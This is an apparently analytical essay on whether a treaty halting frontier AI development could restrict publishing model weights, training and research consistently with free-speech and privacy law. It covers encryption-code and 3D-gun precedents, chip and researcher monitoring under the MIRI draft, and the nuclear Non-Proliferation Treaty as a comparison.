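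The rules treated the same code differently as software and in print. After Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP spread abroad in 1991, prosecutors investigated him for about three years before closing the case without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally send overseas.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish either the code or the academic paper describing it, according to Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). Bernstein sued and won, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the ruling in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

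The appeals court distinguished source code, which people write and read, from object code, which a computer runs. As Krause (2026) explains in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a recent ruling that reviews the older cases, two of the three judges found that cryptographers used source code to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. The third judge saw it as a tool for building an encryption machine. The court expressed no opinion on whether object code is speech, because it had no evidence about how people used object code to communicate. Mark and Scher incorrectly report that the court denied that object code is speech.

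The 1999 ruling has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules and let people post encryption source code without a licence if they notified officials, which made the rehearing moot. Rozenshtein describes the outcome as a settlement that allowed Bernstein to post the code. Because the dispute ended with a policy change, it left open-source developers no binding decision to cite, though they often remember it as a constitutional victory.

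Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on a website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three nearby states, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people also can't read. They said that what the code does matters only in deciding whether a restriction is justified, which courts should judge under intermediate scrutiny. They returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules on encryption met that standard.

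### From DVDs to printable guns

In 1999 Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. Film studios sued under a copyright law that forbids distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that both source and object code can be speech when one programmer uses them to inform another, but it ruled for the studios. The law targeted what the program made a computer do, so the court treated the law as content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny.

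*Corley* is probably the most useful of the older cases for supporters of a release ban, because the government's side won even though the court accepted that code can be speech. The court also held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, even if a user has to click a button before the program runs.

The gun litigation began in 2013, when the State Department told the Texas company Defense Distributed to take down files for the Liberator, a 3D-printed plastic pistol. The company sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let it publish while the case continued, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. The federal government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states objected. New Jersey then made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who was not a licensed gun manufacturer.

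Defense Distributed challenged the New Jersey law too, and lost in the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026. The company had argued that all computer code is speech. Krause, writing for all three judges, rejected this and held that the First Amendment does not cover code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Anyone claiming protection must show that the law restricts a use of code that communicates ideas.

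Judges in the Third Circuit must now consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. Krause disagreed with *Junger* about musical scores, because a score has no purely functional use. Krause also cited cases holding that aeronautical charts resemble a compass more than a book, even though they convey information.

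The court did not decide whether gun files are speech. Defense Distributed's complaint listed many file types without explaining which ones a printer could use or what a reader could learn from them, and the company declined to add details when invited to. A company with better evidence could win under the same test. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even presents the decision as improving technology companies' chances, because it confirms that some code qualifies as speech.

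Two weeks later a federal judge in Florida adopted the test in another case about gun files. In August, Defense Distributed's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement between the Third and Sixth Circuits (Blackman and Flores, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). They argue that judges should consider what code does only after accepting that it is speech, and warn that the new test forces people to prove technical details before a case has properly begun. New Jersey opposed the petition on 25 November, and the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) showed no decision as of 2 December.

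### Are weights more like text or a device?

Advocates of open models have long relied on the encryption cases. The Abundance Institute told the Commerce Department in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication or use of open models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) was more cautious, saying that the government might have to tailor its policies to satisfy the amendment.

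Open-source advocates' best argument is that researchers use weights to check one another's claims, much as Bernstein's colleagues used source code. Developers also choose which texts to include in training and which answers to reward, and the weights reflect those choices.

Another argument relies on the right to receive ideas from foreign sources, which Americans have had since 1965, when the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) applies this right to text that models write. Barthold adds that a company's choice of training data and guardrails is editorial judgement, which the Supreme Court protected for social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, goes further, calling language models pure speech and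 predicting that laws that target them will face strict scrutiny.

Rozenshtein gives the strongest reply. Someone who knows the programming language can read a small model's source code and see how it works, but even an expert can't read its weights, which are billions of numbers used mainly to make a computer produce an output. Rozenshtein also borrows an argument from the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works. If that made the padlock speech, every object would be speech, since every object conveys information about itself.

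Salib, a law professor, argues that a model's output isn't protected speech either, because neither the developer nor the user has thought or endorsed most of what it produces. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. But Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives some protection to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. A release ban would then face a weaker form of First Amendment review even if neither the weights nor the output were speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also accepts that some laws about weights could be unconstitutional.

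Rozenshtein has the better argument about ordinary releases. Most people who download Kimi K3 want to run it, as they would any other program, and would learn nothing by opening the file. Objectors can argue that the weights are stored information that does nothing until someone loads it into other software, but Defense Distributed made the same claim about its gun files and its case still failed.

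Rozenshtein's case is weaker for research. Rozenshtein says that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression, but the Second Circuit did treat it that way in *Corley*, at least when programmers use it to communicate with each other. Weights have also become easier to interpret since 2024. If Cammarata is right that individual neurons are mostly understandable, a specialist with good tools can learn a lot from a model's weights. That doesn't make the weights a message, because nobody chose the numbers to tell a reader something. Biologists can likewise learn a lot from bacteria, which aren't messages either. But a research group that published weights alongside a paper, so that others could test its claims, would have much better evidence of expressive use than Defense Distributed offered.

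Rozenshtein also allows two exceptions. If a developer published weights to protest regulation, the First Amendment would apply, but the government could still win. A ban might also violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as the government couldn't ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. Rozenshtein thought this was a small problem because most people use models through online services. That is less reassuring after the forced shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, since the government can take a service away from everyone at once.

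The shutdown also prompted interest in new lawsuits. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi reports that Dean Ball, the OpenAI strategist who had criticised open weights, called First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI. Ball wanted lawyers to find the best facts for showing that making, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and to stop relying on the slogan "code is speech".

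### Would a release ban survive?

Suppose Congress carried out a treaty by forbidding anyone in the United States to publish the weights of a new model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers could still sell access to the model and publish its source code and papers about it. Suppose also that a court accepted that publishing weights is speech, at least in some cases, and applied intermediate scrutiny.

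A judge would first have to agree that the ban is content-neutral. It probably is, because the threshold depends on how much computation went into the model, not on what the model outputs. The government could also cite *Corley*, since the ban targets what a model can do. A ban on models whose output expresses certain political views would be content-based and would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny.

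The government would then need an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas. Preventing biological attacks and large cyberattacks clearly qualifies. Evidence that officials had acted to protect OpenAI's revenue could hurt the government's case, because that would be a much weaker justification.

Next, the government would have to show that the danger is real and that the ban would reduce it. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court said harms must not be merely conjectural. The government could point to Anthropic's finding that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased what attackers can do. Challengers could reply that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open model by mid-2025. But judges tend to defer to the government on national security. In January 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner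 sold it, the Court accepted the government's prediction of what China might do with Americans' data.

The government would have the most trouble showing that the ban doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. As under the right to science, it would have to explain why it couldn't test each new model and forbid only the dangerous ones. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down buffer zones around abortion clinics because Massachusetts hadn't shown that it had seriously tried less restrictive methods. The government could answer that tests miss dangers and nobody can recall published weights. That is a good argument for caution near the frontier, but a poor one for a fixed threshold that covers a growing number of ordinary models as training gets cheaper.

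Limiting the ban to models that fail a test would make it narrower, but some tests could lead a court to apply strict scrutiny. Testing whether a model can break into a computer measures what it does, while testing whether it can explain how to make a virus more contagious comes closer to judging content. A rule limited to models that failed the second kind of test might still survive strict scrutiny, because preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest.

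Finally, a court would consider whether people had other ways to communicate. Developers could still describe their methods and let outsiders query the model online. Researchers who needed to alter the model would have no real substitute unless the law gave them access to the weights, so an exception for them would strengthen the government's case.

A ban limited to models with demonstrated dangerous abilities would probably pass intermediate scrutiny, while a flat ban at a threshold of 10^24 FLOP seems more likely than not to fail. But the flat ban wouldn't face that test if a court held that publishing weights isn't speech, which it might well do for most commercial releases.

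A training cap is easier to defend. Running thousands of chips looks more like operating a factory than speaking, and the cap would apply to companies that never meant to publish anything. Developers could still argue that the government can't escape the First Amendment by restricting the means of producing speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But that tax singled out the press, unlike a general limit on large training runs.

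### Licences and appeals

If weights are speech, requiring developers to get permission before releasing them would be a prior restraint. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow such a requirement. Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, suggests what procedural protections a licensing system for model weights could need. The Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal, and prove its case there, and that the court must review the refusal promptly. An AI regulator could meet these conditions, but it would need short deadlines and clear reasons for refusing a licence.

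The approval procedure in the MIRI draft would not meet these requirements, because an American court could not compel a Chinese inspector to approve a training run. The draft applies this procedure to training, where the speech claim is weaker. If a treaty applied it to publishing weights, a foreign official could veto what an American published, and a court that considered weights speech would be very unlikely to allow that.

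### The hydrogen bomb article

The MIRI draft's ban on publishing certain research is harder to defend than a ban on releasing weights, because papers and lectures are plainly speech. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about designing or making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person never worked for the government or saw a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

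In 1979 a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to publish. Warren acknowledged that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but feared it could help another country build the bomb sooner. Wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war, which he considered worse than wrongly restricting the press.

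The magazine appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No higher court decided whether the judge's order, or the born-secret rule behind it, was constitutional.

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues cite the born-secret rule as a precedent but note that its constitutionality is unresolved. Mark and Scher favour classifying dangerous AI research but concede that courts would treat this as a classic prior restraint. The government would have to persuade the courts that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

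That would be difficult for most papers on AI training. Someone who read about a more efficient method would still need chips, data and months of work, and the danger from any one paper would depend on many later discoveries. A hydrogen bomb also requires rare materials, but Warren knew what the weapon would do, whereas nobody can say with similar confidence which training method would lead to superintelligence. Mark and Scher suggest that commercial research might receive less protection than academic work, so courts might be more likely to uphold the ban against companies than against universities.

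### Published weights in export law

The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations generally do not apply to software or technical information that its owner has published without restricting further distribution. A company might therefore need a licence to send a confidential file to one foreign customer, but not to post the same file for everyone.

The Biden administration kept this distinction when it first tried to control weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights of any size. Officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time, and no known open model had reached the threshold. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies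 would have had to comply with most of it.

Gomes calls the general exemption a paradox, because the government tries to control access to advanced AI while anyone can download a published model. The June 2026 order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made this look stranger. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the order treated foreigners' access to the models as an export. Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, describes the controls as unprecedented. Customers could use the models but never received their weights. Had Anthropic published the weights without restrictions before the order, the general exemption would have applied to them.

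Gomes attributes the difficulty of restricting published weights partly to the First Amendment, but this overstates how settled the law is. The exemption is mainly a choice by regulators, and they have made exceptions. Since 2020, for example, they have required licences for some files that 3D printers can use to make gun parts, even when the files are online. The Commerce Department could try to do the same for powerful models, but it would then face the constitutional challenge it has so far mostly avoided.

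### What a treaty changes

The United States can't use a treaty to escape the First Amendment. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the military convictions of two women for killing their husbands, American servicemen stationed in Britain and Japan. Agreements with those countries let the United States use military courts, but the justices ruled that the women, as civilians, had a right to trial by jury. Four justices also wrote that no international agreement frees the government from the Constitution.

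The Court applied this principle to speech in *Boos v. Barry* (1988). The District of Columbia had banned signs critical of a foreign government near that government's embassy, and defended the ban partly by citing the United States' duty under international law to protect the dignity of diplomats. The justices struck it down anyway. If publishing weights is speech, an American court would likewise require the government to justify a ban carrying out an AI treaty as though the treaty didn't exist.

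A treaty could still improve the government's evidence. If China were obeying the same limit, a challenger would find it harder to argue that the law restricts speech without preventing harm.

Outside the United States, the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart "information and ideas of all kinds". This wording makes it easier to argue that model weights are protected, because they are information even if they express no idea. Article 10 of the *European Convention on Human Rights* (1950) uses similar language, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to the means of sharing information as well as the content. In 2013 the court accepted that the founders of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, were exercising this freedom, but upheld their convictions because the site helped people infringe copyright.

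Both treaties allow restrictions that pass three tests. The first, legality, requires that people be able to find the rule and understand what it forbids. A published threshold of 10^24 FLOP is clear enough, although a small developer may struggle to calculate its total compute. A ban on research that advances AI towards superintelligence would be much vaguer unless officials listed the methods it covered.

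The restriction must also serve a legitimate aim. Article 19 of the Covenant lists several, including national security, public order, public health and the rights of others. Article 10 adds public safety and the prevention of crime. A government could defend a release ban more easily under these articles than under the right to science, whose list of aims omits national security. Neither article lists shielding a domestic company from competition.

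Necessity would be the hardest test, as in the United States. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in 2011 that a government must identify the precise threat and show that the expression is directly and immediately connected to it. The restriction must also be the least intrusive one that would work. A flat threshold would probably fail this test for the same reason it might fail in an American court. A ban on models that had shown dangerous abilities would have a better chance. The European court gives governments some latitude but looks especially closely at prior restraints.

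Publication can also weaken the case for a ban. In the late 1980s British courts forbade newspapers to print material from *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. The European court accepted the ban at first but found that it violated Article 10 once the book had come out in the United States, because the information was no longer secret. The 2023 treaty proposed by Miotti and Wasil would forbid people even to possess models that are already public. A European government would have trouble showing that this was necessary once thousands of people had copied the weights. The government could argue that weights, unlike a secret, are still worth restricting after they become public because they remain dangerous each time someone runs them.

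These protections would not apply equally to the United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most. The United States has ratified the Covenant, but on terms that prevent people from relying on it directly in American courts. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. An American developer could still ask a judge to suspend a release ban within weeks, but a Chinese developer could do little to challenge one.

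If the judge did so, the United States would still be obligated to China under international law, because a country can't use its own laws as an excuse for breaking a treaty. China might then stop complying too. Drafters could reduce this risk by capping training instead of banning publication, and by exempting research papers. Scher and colleagues would find it hard to accept that exemption, since better training methods could eventually let developers build dangerous models below any cap.

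## Would enforcing the limits require surveillance?

Governments could enforce a limit at data centres, among developers and researchers, at the websites that host weights, or against people who hold or share copies. Inspecting data centres mostly affects companies, while pursuing people with copies could affect anyone who has downloaded a model. The sharing site Hugging Face alone had 8 million users by April 2025. If officials watched individuals as well as companies, a treaty would come closer to the "global panopticon" that critics saw in Plan A.

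The amount of surveillance needed depends partly on the kind of limit. A release ban needs little at first, because officials only have to check what developers post publicly. The pressure to monitor people begins once a banned file is in circulation. A training cap requires governments to inspect data centres, because a company can train a model without telling anyone, but it gives them less reason to track who has a copy of an existing model.

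### Counting and watching chips

Article V of the MIRI draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Owners would have to keep these chips in facilities declared to the coalition's technical body. Each country would have 120 days to find the clusters and register their location, type and number, with serial numbers where possible. It would then update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

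Article VII would allow on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic to monitor what the chips are doing. Operators would declare the jobs they ran, and the technical body could have some rerun to check. Controls on the chips themselves might restrict what they could do. If officials couldn't tell whether a group of chips was breaking the rules, the operator would have to turn it off.

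Most enforcement would not require anyone to read users' conversations. Inspectors mainly need to know whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so a data centre with slow connections could run ChatGPT but not train its successor. Rerunning a customer's job to check it is more intrusive, since the job may contain private data.

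Scher and colleagues argue that these rules would affect few private individuals, because they rarely own $500,000 worth of chips and nobody would exceed the threshold by accident with "a few old gaming consoles". People could keep smaller clusters without registering them. Governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales, but the draft doesn't require a register of every chip. Their argument is a good answer to hobbyists who run models on a gaming computer. University groups and start-ups with larger clusters would come under the rules, though many already rent their computing from data centres.

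Finding the chips could be more intrusive than inspecting them. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues rate search methods by cluster size. Satellite images and electricity records help find the largest sites. For clusters of 100 chips or fewer, the methods they consider very useful to domestic authorities include paying owners to hand over their chips, monitoring the black market, and sting operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers. They don't expect the smallest covered clusters to be registered until the second year, although Article V sets a deadline of 120 days. A government trying to meet that deadline would have reason to search more aggressively.

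The $500,000 figure will also go out of date. Gomes cites an estimate from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. At that rate, the same computing power would cost about $84,000 after five years, which many more people could afford. The MIRI draft would slow this decline by restricting research on better AI chips, and a limit on chip production could raise prices.

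Scher and colleagues also assume that officials don't need to control what people do with existing models. In August 2025, they thought those models probably couldn't contribute much to building superintelligence. They write that if a model could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require "more invasive measures". Models have become much more capable since then, so a treaty adopted now might face this problem from the start.

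### If training keeps getting cheaper

The case for monitoring only large clusters rests mostly on how much computation a capable model needs. Scher and colleagues assume that this amount falls threefold each year. The table applies that rate to a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today, using their figure of 7.3 days for 16 H100s to perform 10^22 operations. They also say that the minimum size of cluster that governments monitor would have to shrink threefold each year to keep verification equally strict. The last column applies that reduction to the limit of 16 H100s.

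| Years from now | Computation needed (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | 0.07 |

After five years, training the model would take about three days on a cluster that nobody has to register. It would also use less than 10^22 FLOP, so the developer wouldn't need approval. To control such models, officials would have to monitor computers about a fifteenth as powerful as one H100. Some gaming graphics cards already exceed that.

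A model of this kind may not be dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose the 10^24 FLOP threshold because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods. But by the same arithmetic, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would reach the three-day mark in a little over nine years, well within the decades the halt might last.

The trend may not continue under a treaty. Developers learn a lot about training methods by building ever larger models, so a cap could slow the discovery of better ones. Progress could also come in jumps. In the 2024 study behind the threefold figure, the transformer alone accounts for a 7.2-fold saving, about two years of average progress. PauseAI expects that people will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. It therefore wants governments to consider limiting improvements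 in hardware too.

Scher and colleagues cite the trend toward more efficient methods as a reason to restrict research. They argue that if nobody finds much more efficient methods, governments won't need to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say doing so is "certainly not morally desirable" whether or not it would work.

Objectors can accept this statement as sincere and still worry, because it is in the commentary and not in the articles. The technical body could lower the 16-chip limit immediately for thirty days if it saw a security risk, and the governing council could then keep the lower limit in place. If research continued in secret or in a country outside the agreement, members would have to accept weaker controls or start monitoring smaller machines. A clause barring officials from lowering the limit below a fixed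 minimum would turn the moral judgement into a rule. But the agreement might then stop working if training became possible on hardware below that minimum, which its supporters would find very hard to accept.

### Watching researchers

Enforcement of a research ban would focus on people rather than machines. Under Article IX of the MIRI draft, each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers working close to restricted topics and punished those who broke the rules. To let countries check on each other, Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields. A researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. Officials could also track these researchers' employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

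The number of people affected depends on how officials define a neighbouring field. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. But they estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and that millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. As a precedent for monitoring employment, they cite a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. Those researchers were a fairly small and identifiable group, and the programme offered them work.

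Open-source developers don't fit this model well. Many are volunteers, and a project may accept code from anyone. A volunteer who improves a training program has no AI employer for officials to question, so officials might have to monitor that person's online activity instead. The research ban therefore creates a more serious privacy problem for the open-source movement than the rules on data centres do.

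Article X adds intelligence gathering. Countries would use satellites, intercepted signals and other means to check on one another, and could share what they found with the technical body. Members would have to refrain from interfering with one another's monitoring when it complies with international law. The draft doesn't require any government to spy, because Scher and colleagues think fear of superintelligence gives governments enough reason to do so anyway.

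The same article protects whistleblowers. Governments would have to prevent retaliation against people who reported violations in good faith, non-disclosure agreements would not bind them, and countries would offer them asylum. Whistleblowing is probably the least intrusive way to discover a secret project, since it relies on people who already know about it. The governing council would have to agree unanimously to each inspection of a suspected site, and no country would face more than 20 inspections a year. The host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and in the meantime foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

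### Hosting sites and personal copies

Opponents of a release ban often say that nobody can enforce it once people have copied the weights. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, disagrees in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants to ban those that fail safety tests. MacCarthy argues that users would have to get a banned model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these businesses. Khawam also thinks that export controls on published models can work, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

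Checking a public hosting site is much less intrusive than searching private files, because people put models there for others to see. The main danger is that hosts will remove too much. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, and many users post modified versions of other people's models. A host that faced penalties for missing a banned model might also take down harmless related models. Cloud companies would have a harder job, because they might have to inspect what customers were running on rented machines.

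Copyright law shows that governments can restrict files without watching every user. Since 1998, American hosts have been able to avoid liability by removing infringing files when the copyright owner complains, without having to monitor their users. Piracy became less convenient but didn't end. Record companies also tried to deter individuals by taking legal action against about 35,000 people between 2003 and 2008, but they abandoned the campaign and file sharing continued.

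Bans on images of child sexual abuse go further, since many countries also criminalize possession. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. Privacy advocates warned that governments would demand additions to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. Extending that approach to weights, or to algorithms as PauseAI suggests, would raise the same fear and probably have less public support, because most people who download a model mean no harm.

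MacCarthy, by contrast, takes copyright and child abuse material as evidence that an imperfect ban can still be worth having. On this view, ordinary companies would find outlawed models as unattractive as other goods on the dark web. This is convincing if the aim is to reduce casual misuse. But if a government believes that one copy in the wrong hands could cause a catastrophe, it will be under pressure to pursue every copy. MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach foreign hosts and customers, and wants cooperation with China to make up for this. A treaty could help, because the more hosts it covered, the less reason officials would have to target individuals.

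The 2023 treaty's ban on possessing models above its cap would apply directly to individuals, and capable models already run on personal computers. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B runs on high-end ones. To enforce a ban on possessing a model of that size, officials would have to search people's devices or require software that reported what was on them.

HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 13* points out that dissidents can use a downloaded model without exposing their activity to an authoritarian government or the companies it controls. Under such a government, a ban on possession would give the police another excuse to seize a dissident's computer. This objection is very strong against the 2023 treaty but much weaker against the MIRI draft, which lets people keep existing models.

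### The civil-liberties case

In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any foreigner whose project could produce a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Digital-rights groups responded with concerns about monitoring AI training. CDT (2024) supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American servers but objected to both requirements.

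CDT argued that the reporting rule would force many companies to break the Stored Communications Act. Under that law, officials generally need a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain these companies' customer records. The rule was also vague. It covered models with "potential capabilities" that someone could use maliciously, including for disinformation, and CDT thought this might describe almost any large model.

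The identity checks would have affected Americans too, because a provider can't pick out foreigners without checking everyone. A driving licence doesn't prove citizenship or permanent residence, so providers would probably have asked for passports or green cards and kept copies in case of an audit. CDT was especially concerned about journalists, dissidents and business people who travel abroad. Providers would have kept foreign customers' names, payment details, and the time and IP address of each visit until two years after the account closed or was last used.

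Industry and human-rights groups made related complaints. CCIA (2024) and other trade associations said in a joint letter that cloud providers don't readily have information about their customers' AI training, so they would have to collect it before they could report it. GNI, a coalition that includes companies and human-rights groups, warned that large stores of customer data would attract government demands and hackers.

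These objections concerned a national rule, and a treaty could make them more serious. The MIRI draft doesn't contain the same identity checks, but its technical body would collect declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. It would have to pass all of this to the United States and China unfiltered. An American court could require a warrant before American officials saw a customer's records, but it couldn't control what Chinese officials did with information they received under the treaty.

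The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another digital-rights group, is more concerned about governments' own use of AI. Testifying for the group in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that the high cost of following people once protected their privacy. AI can now combine location data, social media posts and other records into an intimate picture of someone's life. He also said that China already uses AI to identify dissent.

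Supporters of a halt can use this argument too, since better AI would make surveillance cheaper still. Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance among the dangers that a halt would reduce. But governments would keep the models they already have and could use them to search the records that enforcement produced. If enforcement is limited to large data centres, the supporters seem to have the better argument, because counting chips reveals little about anyone's private life. Their argument is weaker if officials also monitor researchers' contacts or search home computers, which would reveal much more.

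### Safeguards

The MIRI draft already contains some protections. Inspectors examining a training run could not take storage devices or data out of the facility. Their access to training data, which may include medical or other personal information, would be supervised and logged. Interview reports would keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. These protections are weaker where the draft leaves a category open, as it does with research close to the restricted topics.

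Multilateral control protects countries better than it protects people. The inspected country would have to approve the inspectors, and each member of the governing council could block an inspection. But only governments could use the draft's procedure for settling disputes, so a researcher who thought an interview was harassment would have to rely on national courts, which offer little protection in some countries. Guariglia asks for enforceable limits on government surveillance and meaningful oversight by judges. A treaty could adopt the same standard by requiring an independent judge to authorise any search of a home or personal device.

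Scher and colleagues also suggest transparency, though much of the information in their system would be confidential. The technical body could still publish the number of inspections, interviews and searches each year, which would show whether enforcement was spreading from companies to individuals. CDT advised the Commerce Department that companies should collect less data, keep it for a shorter time, and destroy identity documents promptly after checking them, and this advice would suit a treaty as well.

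The most promising technical safeguard is a way to verify that a company is following the rules without seeing its model or its customers' data. Gomes favours chip-level attestation, in which a chip produces verifiable evidence about the work it has done. Combined with hardware that keeps data confidential during processing, this could make such verification possible. Gomes proposes such controls as an alternative to restricting weights, and lists civil liberties among the problems the system would have to solve.

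The monitoring technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the best versions would take two to five years to develop, and they saw no significant progress in the following year. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips, so monitoring would be most intrusive in the treaty's first years. Better chips could later make many of those visits unnecessary. In a home computer, though, the same mechanism would introduce monitoring that people don't have now.

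## Does the nuclear treaty comparison create haves and have-nots?

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), in force since 1970, is the best-known precedent for international inspection of a whole technology. Critics have long complained that it lets a few countries keep weapons it forbids to everyone else. An AI treaty could provoke the same complaint, because countries without frontier laboratories would lose access to new downloadable models while the leading countries kept what they had already built.

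### The nuclear bargain

Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Article I bars these five from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other countries to get them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires only these other members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

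In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and requires members to share equipment, materials and information as fully as possible. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts. But none of the five has given up its weapons, and New START, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

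India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998, when Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, described the system as "nuclear apartheid". In 2008, the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rule against trading with countries that refuse full inspections. India could then buy reactors and fuel without giving up its weapons, which was unfair to the countries that had renounced theirs or agreed never to build them.

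In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every member. South Africa, which had dismantled its small nuclear arsenal before joining the NPT in 1991, later ratified the 2017 treaty. None of the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons has ratified it.

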